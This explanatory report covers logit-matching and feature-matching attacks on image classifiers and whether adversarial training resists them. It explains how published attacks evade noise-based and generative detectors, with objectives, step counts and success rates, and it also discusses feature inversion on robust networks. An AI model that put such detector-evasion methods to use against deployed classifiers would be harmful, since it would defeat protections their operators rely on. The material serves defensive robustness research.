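# Robustness of adversarially trained classifiers to attacks that match another class's logits

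## What is a logit-matching attack, and what is an adversarially trained classifier?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Small changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the classifier return the wrong label. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example. A logit-matching attack makes one by slightly altering a picture of one thing until its logits, the scores the classifier computes for it, come close to those of a real picture of something else. Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. Developers generate these examples throughout training and fit the classifier to them instead of to the unaltered pictures.

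### Features, logits and labels

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. The images in CIFAR-10, a research collection of colour photographs in ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so one image x is a list of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The classifiers in this report are neural networks, which consist of layers. Each layer turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list, using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly.

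The last two lists matter most. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, define the features R(x) as the activations, or outputs, of the layer just before the final one. This list is usually far shorter than the image. In CaffeNet, a network from 2014 that trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, 154,587 input numbers shrink to 4,096 features. The final layer is then a plain linear map:

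z(x) = W R(x) + b

The vector z(x) has one entry per class, called a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest.

The softmax function converts logits into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). It keeps the order of the classes but discards some information, since adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Matching another picture's logits is therefore somewhat stricter than matching its probabilities.

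### The perturbation budget and the standard attack

Without a limit on the changes, the attacker could swap one picture for another. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the change δ = x' − x between the original picture x and the altered picture x', and its meaning depends on how that size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, max |δ_i|. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, √(Σ δ_i²). The CIFAR-10 benchmarks surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) set ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

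Under the ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may shift all 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255. That change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget does, however, let the attacker move one colour value by 127 steps while leaving the others unchanged.

Most of this research assumes an attacker who knows the network's weights. Such an attacker can pick a loss L, usually a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and compute its gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction and rate at which the loss would change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them, starts at a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

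x_(i+1) = Proj_B( x_i + α · sign(∇L(x_i, y)) )

Here y is the true label, α is the step size and B is the set of all pictures within the budget. The sign function moves every colour value by the full step in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the ℓ∞ version. In the ℓ2 version, the attacker follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. Proj_B then returns the picture to B. For example, seven steps of size 2 could change a colour value by 14, but with a budget of 8 the projection limits the change to 8.

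PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst permitted image, but Mądry and his co-authors argued from experiment that it comes close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. These were cross-entropy losses, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. Logit matching uses a different objective, and their evidence doesn't directly show how well PGD does on it.

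### Three things an attacker might want

An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label and raises the loss on the true one. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong label t and lowers the loss on that. In logit matching the attacker picks a real image x_t of another class, records its logits, and looks within the budget for the x' that minimises

||z(x') − z(x_t)||²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two logit vectors. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, used this objective with PGD to get past a detector that inspects logits. The target need not be a single image. Hosseini and colleagues, in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), independently aimed at the average logits of a whole class.

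An invented example shows how the aims differ. Suppose a real picture of a dog has logits (2, 6, 1) for cat, dog and truck, and the attacker starts from a picture of a cat with logits (7, 3, 0).

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Any wrong label? | The label "dog"? | Squared distance from (2, 6, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 3, 0), untouched cat | no | no | 35 |
| (4, 3, 4.5) | yes | no | 25.25 |
| (1, 15, 0) | yes | yes | 83 |
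| (2.2, 5.7, 1.1) | yes | yes | 0.14 |

The third row is a clear success for a targeted attacker, because "dog" wins by 14. But it is a worse match than the unmodified cat image, because its logits are further from the real dog's. Only the last row meets the goals of all three attackers.

Matching also differs in having no natural stopping point. The distance that remains when the attack stops is the residual, and someone has to decide how small it must be to count as a match. If only the label matters, the threshold can be calculated exactly. The real dog picture has a logit gap of 4, so changing its label requires moving the logits by a squared distance of at least 4²/2 = 8. Any squared residual below 8 therefore guarantees the label "dog". Above 8 the label is not guaranteed, but a poor match can still produce "dog", as the logits (3.5, 4, 3) do with a squared residual of 10.25.

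### Feature adversaries

The idea of matching a real image's internal activations, and not just its label, goes back to Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took a source image and a guide image from different classes, chose one layer of the network, and searched near the source for an image whose activations at that layer were as close as possible to the guide's. They usually let each colour value change by at most 10 out of 255, an ℓ∞ budget slightly larger than the one now common for CIFAR-10. They searched with L-BFGS-B, an older optimiser that handles limits on individual values directly. They called the results feature adversaries, to distinguish them from label adversaries, which are made only to produce a wrong label.

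This objective doesn't use labels, but the predicted labels still changed. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs matched at CaffeNet's feature layer, the network returned the guide's label in 95 cases and the source's label in none. Several other networks returned the guide's label in 97 to 100% of cases. On average, the distance between the altered picture's features and the guide's was 12% of the original distance between source and guide at the full budget, and 32% at half the budget. Layers nearer the input were harder to match. At the second convolutional layer, which responds to small patches of the image, 66% of the distance remained at the full budget.

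Sabour and colleagues also tried an untrained CaffeNet with random orthonormal weights, and the remaining distance at the feature layer was again 12%. They suggested that the network's structure might be one cause of the phenomenon, independent of training. If structure were the only cause, adversarial training could hardly help, since it changes the weights and not the structure.

On low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, the method often needed a budget so large that traces of the guide became visible. Features can also be harder to match than logits (the raw class scores) on the same network. After CaffeNet was trained further on photographs sorted by style, matching the features often stopped well short of the guide, while matching the logits still worked readily.

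### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss on the training pictures small, and the result is a standard classifier. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each picture with the worst loss within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, and E is the average over pictures x and their labels y. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training against that attack. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it. For each batch of CIFAR-10 pictures, they ran seven steps of PGD with a budget of 8 out of 255, then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. The resulting network is a robust classifier, although robustness here is a matter of degree. The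 objective contains only the loss on the true label and doesn't refer to the logits of other pictures, so any resistance to logit matching would have to be a by-product.

Robustness is usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Clean accuracy is the same share without an attack. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, while the same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy after standard training. By spring 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, with the help of 300 million synthetic training images. By comparison, the 98 robust models that Bunzel compares at this budget average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the best standard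 model has 99.50% clean accuracy.

Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) makes this point, and the RobustBench leaderboard contains an example. A model called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, which would rank it first. An attack adapted to the model's unusual components lowers the score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

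Robust accuracy also limits logit matching. A close enough match forces the wrong label, as the example with the dog showed, so if no permitted change can flip a picture's label, none can bring its logits very near those of another class. For the best CIFAR-10 model, this protects at most about 74% of the test pictures. The model mislabels about 6% even without an attack, and for the rest we can infer from robust accuracy only that a permitted change can cause a wrong label. Finding out how near the logits can come to those of a chosen real image requires a separate measurement.

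Logit matching is easy to confuse with adversarial logit pairing, a training method that adds a penalty to pull the logits of a clean picture and its perturbed copy together. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported 27.9% accuracy for this method under targeted attack on ImageNet. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reduced a released model's accuracy to 0.6% by running PGD for more steps. Mosbach and colleagues found that logit pairing added little to plain adversarial training.

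With a budget of 8/255, the logit-matching attack of Tramèr and colleagues changed a standard CIFAR-10 classifier's label every time. They predicted that the attack would probably fail on a robust classifier. It is still an open question whether they were right and, if so, why.

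## Why does logit matching defeat detectors built on standard classifiers?

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate check that rejects pictures with signs of manipulation. The attacker then has to find one small change that both produces a wrong label and passes the check. Many detectors base their check on the classifier's own logits or features, and logit matching works especially well against these.

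The best-documented case is the noise test, which *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proposed as an addition to already trained networks. The test needs only the picture and the logits.

### From logits to an alarm

Suppose the classifier predicts class y for a picture x. For every other class i, the noise test first computes the difference

d_i(x) = z_i(x) − z_y(x)

which is negative, because y has the largest logit. It then adds random noise η to the picture, computes the difference again and averages the change over many draws of the noise:

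D_i(x) = E_η[ d_i(x + η) − d_i(x) ]

A positive D_i means that noise shifts the classifier's output towards class i and away from y. Noise also shifts the output a little for real pictures, since it tends to make a classifier less certain. The size of this shift depends on the pair of classes. Adding noise to a picture of a cat may shift the output much more towards "dog" than towards "truck".

Roth and colleagues therefore standardise the drift. For each pair of classes, they compute the mean and standard deviation of the drift over real training pictures of class y, then subtract that mean from D_i and divide by the standard deviation. For any pair, a score of 3 means the drift is three standard deviations above that pair's mean.

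Each pair also has its own threshold. The authors chose the thresholds on a separate set of real and attacked pictures, to catch as many attacks as possible while flagging fewer than 1% of the real pictures, or 5% in some of the harder experiments. On CIFAR-10 a picture gets nine scores, one for each class other than the predicted one, and the detector flags the picture if any score reaches its threshold. The full version repeats the procedure with uniform, Bernoulli and Gaussian noise at several strengths, using 256 noisy copies for each, and takes a majority vote.

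The test works because adversarial examples drift differently from real pictures under noise, as Roth and colleagues found. When PGD has made a classifier label a cat "dog", adding noise partly undoes the attack, and the logits drift back towards "cat". The test can therefore also suggest the original label, by naming the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most.

Their explanation is geometric. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the distance from an adversarial picture to its original was only about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other picture in the dataset. When they moved away from the adversarial picture in random directions, they found the true class on all sides, and they called the narrow region it surrounded an "adversarial cone". Noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class but never made it the most probable, so adding noise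 and reading off the new label would not have worked.

The drift also depends on the network being nonlinear. If the logits were a linear function of the pixels, zero-mean noise would leave them unchanged on average, and D_i would be zero for every picture, real or adversarial.

### The claimed detection rates

Roth and colleagues evaluated the noise test on CIFAR-10 against several attacks. One was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, whereas PGD changes the image as much as the perturbation budget allows.

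| Attack | Network | Attacked pictures flagged | Real pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 7-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 7-layer network | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 | 7-layer network | 91.6% | 4.8% |
| PGD, aware of the defence | wide ResNet | 71.4% | 4.5% |

On five ImageNet networks, the test flagged between 99.6% and 99.9% of PGD attacks.

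The last row of the table shows the result against an attacker who knows about the noise. At each step, this attacker averages the loss over 100 noisy copies of the picture so that the wrong label survives the noise. Roth and colleagues also tried computing gradients through the statistical test itself, but averaging worked better. They concluded that even an attacker who knew the defence could not evade the detector. The 71.4% detection rate means that more than a quarter of the attacks still got through, but it was strong for the time. An earlier detector based on random changes inside the network had caught only 2% of attacks in a comparable setting.

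An independent version of the test did less well. Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, rebuilt it on standard networks and tried it against weaker attackers, who could not see the weights and had to prepare their attacks on a substitute network. The share of attacked pictures handled correctly rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by only 2.32 points on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothes. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell by about 21 points, compared with 0.2 points for Roth and colleagues, who added a correction step that relabels flagged pictures. The two versions differ in their noise and calibration, so the gap doesn't show that the original figures were wrong, but it does suggest that the test is sensitive to how it is set up.

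### Too confident or too fragile

Tramèr and colleagues began by asking what ordinary attacks do to the test statistic. They split the drift towards class i into two terms:

D_i(x) = s1 + s2

s1 = E_η[ z_i(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ]

s2 = z_y(x) − z_i(x)

s2 is the predicted class's lead over class i on the submitted picture. s1 is the average of the same lead after noise is added, with its sign reversed. A confident classifier gives a real picture a large s2, but most of the lead remains after noise is added, so s1 is almost equally negative and the two nearly cancel. An attacker has to make them cancel as well.

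The examples below use invented numbers to compare different attacks. Each is a picture of a cat, altered so that the classifier labels it "dog", and i is the class "cat". Leaving out the standardisation, suppose the test flags any sum above 1.

| Picture labelled "dog" | s2 | s1 | Sum | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 4 | −3.8 | 0.2 | no |
| Cat, after ordinary PGD | 14 | −8 | 6 | yes |
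| Cat, after the smallest change that works | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 | yes |
| Cat, after PGD averaged over noise | 14 | −11 | 3 | yes |
| Cat, with the real dog's logits | 4 | −3.3 | 0.7 | no |

Ordinary PGD fails because of s2. It usually uses the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on the wrong label is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the wrong label's lead. This loss keeps falling as m grows and never reaches a minimum, so once the label has flipped, the attack uses the rest of its budget to make the classifier more certain of the wrong label. Noise then removes much of this abnormally large lead, and the detector picks up the drop.

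Measurements by Roth and colleagues fit this account. Their adversarial images lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 from the nearest class boundary, compared with 0.27 for real images. They argued from this that closeness to a boundary could not be what made the attacks detectable. The same figures also show that PGD had pushed the images further into the wrong class than real images usually lie within a class. The detection rate barely changed between 10 and 1,000 attack steps.

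The Carlini–Wagner attack has the opposite problem. It stops close to the decision boundary, so the wrong label has hardly any lead and s2 is small. But a little noise is enough to return the image to its true class, which makes s1 positive.

Averaging PGD over noise, as the attacker in the 71.4% experiment did, helps with s1 but doesn't limit s2, because higher confidence still improves the attack's objective. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a successful attack must leave the classifier no more confident, and no less stable under noise, than it is on an average real picture.

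### Copying the logits of a real picture

Logit matching meets the first of these conditions almost by definition. If the residual reaches zero, the altered picture's lead over every other class is the same as that of the real picture x_t, and s2 is normal for all nine classes at once. If the distance between the two logit vectors is r, no lead can be off by more than √2 · r. Unlike the cross-entropy loss, the matching objective has a minimum, so it penalises an attack that overshoots the real picture's confidence.

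The objective doesn't control s1 in the same way, because s1 depends on the logits of noisy pictures near x', and the pixels of x' are still almost those of a cat picture. Two pictures can have the same logits and respond quite differently to noise, so experiments are needed to show whether matching the logits at x' alone is enough.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the matching attack on CIFAR-10, using Roth and colleagues' released code, a wide ResNet and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack fooled the classifier every time. With one source of Gaussian noise, the detector flagged 17% of the attacks. With ten sources it flagged only 10%, although classifying a single picture now took thousands of passes through the network. More sources create more chances of a false alarm, so the detector has to be less sensitive to each one. Bringing s2 back to normal was therefore enough for most attacks to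 evade detection, even though the attack didn't account for the noise.

They then dealt with s1 by averaging the matching objective over noise. In outline, the attacker minimises

E_η[ ||z(x' + η) − z(x_t)||² ]

and estimates the gradient from random noisy copies, a technique called expectation over transformation. The attack again fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged none of the pictures. That is a lower rate than for real pictures, some of which always set off false alarms.

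In the 71.4% experiment, Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the noise but optimized the wrong objective. Both that attacker and the logit-matching attacker averaged their loss over the noise, and both worked on a wide ResNet. Detection fell from 71.4% to zero when the loss rewarded logits that resemble a real image's instead of rewarding confidence.

An attack can also balance confidence against stability without matching logits. A detector that Hu and colleagues published in 2019 checked the two separately. It rejected a picture if noise changed the class probabilities too much, or if an attack needed too many steps to change the label, which is a sign of excessive confidence. Tramèr and colleagues noted that a matching attack was an option here too, but they instead ran 100 steps of PGD to get a confident wrong label, then moved the picture back along a straight line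 towards the original. They often found a point on the line that passed both checks.

### Aiming at the average of a class

Logit mimicry, the attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, steers the altered picture's logits towards a class's average logits, recorded for both clean and noisy images. Tramèr and colleagues used single pictures instead of class averages.

The noise test standardises a picture's drift by subtracting the average drift of real pictures in the predicted class, which is the difference between that class's noisy and clean profiles. If an altered picture matched both profiles exactly, its standardised score would be zero for every class, which is the average for real pictures in the predicted class.

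The experiments used a ResNet-56 with 92.7% clean accuracy. They included both the original noise test and a strengthened version that replaced its fixed thresholds with a trained classifier that takes the logits as input. With both set to allow 5% false alarms, the original test caught at most 2.2% of the mimicry attacks and the trained version at most 1.6%. Both rates are below the false-alarm rate, as in the experiment by Tramèr and colleagues.

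Detectors retrained on examples of mimicry caught 62.7% and 83.1% of such attacks in the two cases reported, but only 1.7% and 2.9% once the attacker could target the retrained detectors. One likely reason for the initial improvement is that real pictures of dogs have widely scattered logits, so a group of pictures with logits close to the class average is unusual. An attacker who copies the logits of a different real picture each time would avoid this clustering, though the paper's retrained detectors were not tested against this attack.

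### Matching the features of a generative classifier

The noise test is simple enough to analyse with algebra. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a much more complicated defence, a generative classifier that Li and colleagues published in 2019. A generative classifier models how pictures of each class arise and picks the class whose model best accounts for the given picture. In this one, an encoder turns the picture into random hidden codes, separately for each class. Two decoders then try to recover the picture and the label from the codes, and the class's logit combines four scores for the result.

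On CIFAR-10 the defence first passes the picture through part of VGG, a pretrained image network, and works on the activations Φ(x) of an inner layer. A detector then compares the output class probabilities with the average probabilities of training pictures in the same class. It rejects the input if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is too large.

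Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four scores, the one for the label, varied much between classes. PGD on that score alone brought accuracy below 5%, and the detector flagged only 10% of these attacks on CIFAR-10. To evade detection on the rest, they first tried to minimise the divergence itself, which was slow and didn't work. Next they matched the label scores from the decoder to those of a real picture of another class, and 99% of the attacks got past both the classifier and the detector. Finally, they matched the VGG activations by minimising ||Φ(x') − Φ(x_t)||², and all of the attacks got past both.

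The last attack targets Φ(x), the only input to the encoder, the decoders and the detector. If Φ(x') equals Φ(x_t), all three behave as they would on the real picture x_t, and even the random codes follow the same distribution. The attacker therefore needs to know which activations the detector depends on, but not how it works.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the defence has no VGG stage, and each attack succeeded 90% of the time. The model's randomness seems to explain the failures, since it also mislabelled about one in ten unaltered digits by chance. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, a version of PGD that stopped as soon as it had fooled the detector succeeded every time.

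### Which detectors are exposed

If a detector computes its score as a function h of the logits, and an altered image x' has the same logits as a real image x_t, then h(z(x')) = h(z(x_t)). The detector can therefore reject the altered image only by rejecting the real one too. The same holds when the attack matches features and the detector uses those, no matter how many statistics it computes from them. If the match leaves a small residual, the two scores are close, provided that h doesn't change abruptly.

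The rule only partly covers the noise test, because that test runs new pictures x' + η through the whole network. Matching logits at x' alone left 10% to 17% of the attacks detectable, so Tramèr and colleagues had to match them over the noise as well. The rule also doesn't apply to a detector that examines the pixels directly or uses a second network, because matching the first network's logits determines neither the pixels nor the second network's output.

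*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also found that detectors fail, although its attacks optimise against the detector's score instead of copying a real picture. It tested a range of detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, all of which measure how far a picture's features lie from those of the training data. Every detector failed against an attacker who knew which one was in use and could compute its gradients. However, the changes to the pictures were large, with an ℓ2 length of around 12, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks limited to small changes.

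*Learning to Verify* (2026) reports more success with a detector trained on attacks that target it, but 53.8% of PGD attacks still got past it, compared with 99.8% without that training. Given a random attacked picture and a random real one, the detector without that training rated the attacked picture as more suspicious in only 0.98% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

The successful matching attacks of 2019 and 2020 all targeted standard networks. The wide ResNet of Roth and colleagues had 96.2% clean accuracy but only 2.6% under PGD. As far as the papers report, neither the ResNet-56 in the mimicry study nor the VGG network in the generative classifier was adversarially trained. Roth and colleagues measured the accuracy of some robust classifiers, but only as a rival defence, and did not add the noise test to them. On the standard networks, a budget of 8/255 was enough to give almost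 any image the logits or inner activations of an image from another class. All of these attacks depend on being able to do this, and adversarial training may prevent it.

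## How close can a small perturbation bring a robust network's features to those of another image?

Tramèr and colleagues based their prediction on an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, who wanted to know whether adversarial training gives a network better features, in the sense that pictures with similar features also look similar. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues tried to give one picture the features of another, on a standard network and on a robust one.

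### The networks and the objective

The main comparison used ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design. Most of the results come from Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". For adversarial training, Engstrom and colleagues used an ℓ2 budget of ε = 3 (with colour values from 0 to 1) and seven PGD steps of length 0.5.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 3 |
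|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | standard | 98.0% | 4.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | robust | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | standard | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | robust | 57.9% | 35.2% |

The last column is for 20 steps of PGD, and running 100 steps made little difference.

These pictures are much larger than those in CIFAR-10. At the usual 224 by 224 pixels, each has 150,528 colour values, so a change of length 3 spread evenly over them shifts each value by only about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

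The attack starts from a source picture x and looks for the change δ that minimises

||R(x + δ) − R(x_t)||₂

where x_t is the target picture. Source and target were random test pictures, and the authors mention no rule that they had to come from different classes. Dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes. If the draw was even across those classes, about 37% of the pairs shared a broad class. Such pairs are probably easier to match, so the results may understate how hard it is to match features across classes.

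### Matching within a growing radius

For an attacker, the most relevant version of the experiment is the one that limits the length of δ. Engstrom and colleagues set a radius r, ran PGD inside it, and repeated this for larger and larger radii. They plotted

d(r) = min_{||δ||₂ ≤ r} ||R(x + δ) − R(x_t)||₂ / ||R(x_t)||₂

which is the residual as a fraction of the length of the target's feature vector. A value of 0 is a perfect match, and a picture whose features were all zero would score exactly 1. The division makes it possible to compare networks whose features differ in overall size.

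Suppose a network has two features. The target image's features are (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the source image's are (4, 0). The distance between them is 4.12, so the curve starts at 4.12/5, or 0.82. If the attack reaches (3, 3), the distance falls to 1 and the curve to 0.2. Sabour and colleagues divided by the initial distance instead, which would give 1/4.12, or 24%, for the same attack. Their figure of 12% for CaffeNet is therefore not on the same scale as this plot.

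On the standard network, PGD consistently came close to the target's features without moving far from the source. On the robust network, it could not match them closely until the radius was much larger than the 3 used in training.

The failure to match features inside radius 3 is unsurprising, because robust accuracy, which was about 82% here, limits feature matching just as it limits logit matching. The plot also shows something new, that resistance did not collapse just beyond radius 3, even though adversarial training did not directly require the network to resist perturbations that large.

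Perturbations with an ℓ2 norm much larger than 3 can still look small. On images of this size, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 12.2, four times the training radius. The experiment used only ℓ2 limits, so it doesn't directly measure how well an attack with that budget would work.

Engstrom and colleagues also examined the images that PGD produced on the robust network under a tight limit. Their features matched the target's poorly, but recognisable traits of the target had begun to appear in the images. On the standard network, by contrast, images with nearly the target's features looked almost identical to the source.

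### Matching without a limit

In the other version of the experiment, PGD took 10,000 steps of length 1 within a radius of 1,000. Two images of this size can differ by at most 388, so the perturbation was effectively unlimited. Researchers call this inversion because it recovers an image from a list of features.

On the robust network, the search produced an image that resembled the target in its main content but not in every detail, while on the standard network the result often still looked like the source. Engstrom and colleagues found the same difference on the full ImageNet dataset. Inversion on the robust network also worked from different source images and from random noise, and for targets from classes the network had never trained on.

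A search with no limit on the perturbation finds an image with the target's features, but not necessarily the one nearest to the source image. Only a search limited to a radius around the source measures how large a perturbation an attacker needs. The evidence from inversion also consisted mostly of example images, so readers have to judge the resemblance themselves.

Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) tested that judgement in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* They inverted the features of 100 pictures per network, starting from random noise, and asked paid online workers whether each result looked more like the target or the noise. Their robust networks were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet.

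| Dataset | Network | Closer to target, robust | Closer to target, standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 98.7% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Inception-v3 | 82.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 38.8% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 95.5% | 0.0% |

The contrast depends on the architecture, though it is not unique to ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the robust VGG-16 had almost the same robust accuracy as the robust ResNet-18 (48.4% versus 50.9%), yet workers usually judged its inverted pictures closer to the noise. When asked to pick the right target out of three, they succeeded for 55% of the VGG-16 pictures, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

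Resemblance can also vary between pictures on a single network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applied the same inversion to a student network, which learns robustness from a larger robust network. Inversion recovered clear object shapes only for pictures that the student was able to learn.

### Could a better search have found a closer match?

The curve d(r) is defined as a minimum, but PGD only gives an upper bound on it. If the robust network's gradients led PGD in the wrong direction, a close match might exist within a small radius without appearing in the plot. Engstrom and colleagues don't report how many image pairs or PGD steps they used for the plot, which makes this harder to judge.

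PGD found good matches on the same robust network when the radius was large, so its gradients can't be useless, but they could still partly fail at small radii. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes one possible cause. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and then pass back no gradient. When Feather and colleagues tried to match the outputs of such units from a noisy start, many units were stuck at zero, and they had to change the gradient rule at that layer to make progress. Engstrom and colleagues describe no such change. The problem should be milder in a ResNet-50 because each feature is an average over many ReLU outputs and passes back no gradient only if all of them are zero.

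A different optimiser gave the same contrast in inversion with no limit on the perturbation. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. Starting from noisy grey, APGD recovered the original picture from a robust encoder, including small details such as text, but produced uninterpretable images with the ordinary encoder.

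Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, pointed out that inversion might work better on robust networks because their gradients are more useful, because they retain more information about the image, or both. To separate the two explanations, they trained a second network to reconstruct images directly from a classifier's logits, without gradient search over pixels. Four people compared reconstructions of 64 ImageNet images from a robust and a standard ResNet-152, and judged the robust network's closer to the original in 76.5% of comparisons. So better gradients are not the whole explanation. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) also reports better reconstructions from robust features, using a generator trained on an inner layer of AlexNet, an older and shallower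 network.

Neither a trained generator nor APGD without a norm limit searches for the nearest match. Lowering the upper bound on d(r) would require repeating the norm-limited experiment with more steps, several random starts and other optimisers.

### Other layers and training norms

Feather and colleagues extended inversion to many layers and to networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations. They call the images it produces model metamers, after the term for physically different colours that look the same to people. Their robust networks included AlexNets and three ResNet-50s, one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and the other two with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Mądry is an author of both papers, so this is not a fully independent replication.

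Each search began from noise and ran for 24,000 steps. A picture was kept only if the network gave it the target's label and its activations matched the target's better than chance on three measures, with chance estimated from a million random pairs of pictures. Participants then saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories.

For every robust network, people recognised the matched pictures significantly more often than those from the standard network. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not improve recognition, so the effect depends on the perturbations being adversarial. But pictures matched at late layers remained harder to recognise than natural ones, whichever norm the network had trained with. This result is weaker than the 99.5% that Nanda and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, probably because naming an object after a brief glimpse is harder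 than deciding whether a picture looks more like a dog or like noise.

More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable matches. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, looked for single pictures that match a target on several networks at once, using layers at 20%, 50% and 80% of each network's depth. With groups of robust networks, even the deepest of these layers gave natural-looking pictures that closely resembled the target. This held for convolutional networks, such as ResNet, and for transformers, which combine information from all parts of a picture at every layer. However, other networks often failed to recognise the pictures from the robust transformers.

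Lukas and colleagues also tried limiting the change in each colour value to 8/255 and 0.3, but only with standard networks. They measured whether other networks recognised the resulting images, not how closely the activations matched, so this run doesn't replicate the norm-limited plot.

Two further studies compared how different networks respond to the same inverted images. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), every search started from an image of a different class than the target, as a matching attack would. More robust networks made more similar predictions on the resulting images. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10, after adversarial training, images that share features on one network tend to share them on another, even if the architectures differ. Matches found on a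 standard network are more often specific to that network.

### Matches that don't resemble the target

Engstrom and colleagues suggested that on robust networks, two pictures may have to look alike to have similar features. Nanda and colleagues found exceptions by changing the objective, optimizing a picture both to match the target's features and to look different from the target. They measured the visual difference with LPIPS, a score that uses the early layers of an ImageNet network and is tuned to human judgements.

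The search then found pictures that looked nothing like the target, even on robust networks. Measured by LPIPS, the share of matches closer to the target than to the starting noise fell from 83% to 1% for the robust DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, and from 51% to 14% for the robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because Nanda and colleagues evaluated the search with much the same score it was optimising. They describe the features of all their matches as very similar to the target's, but they don't give the residuals.

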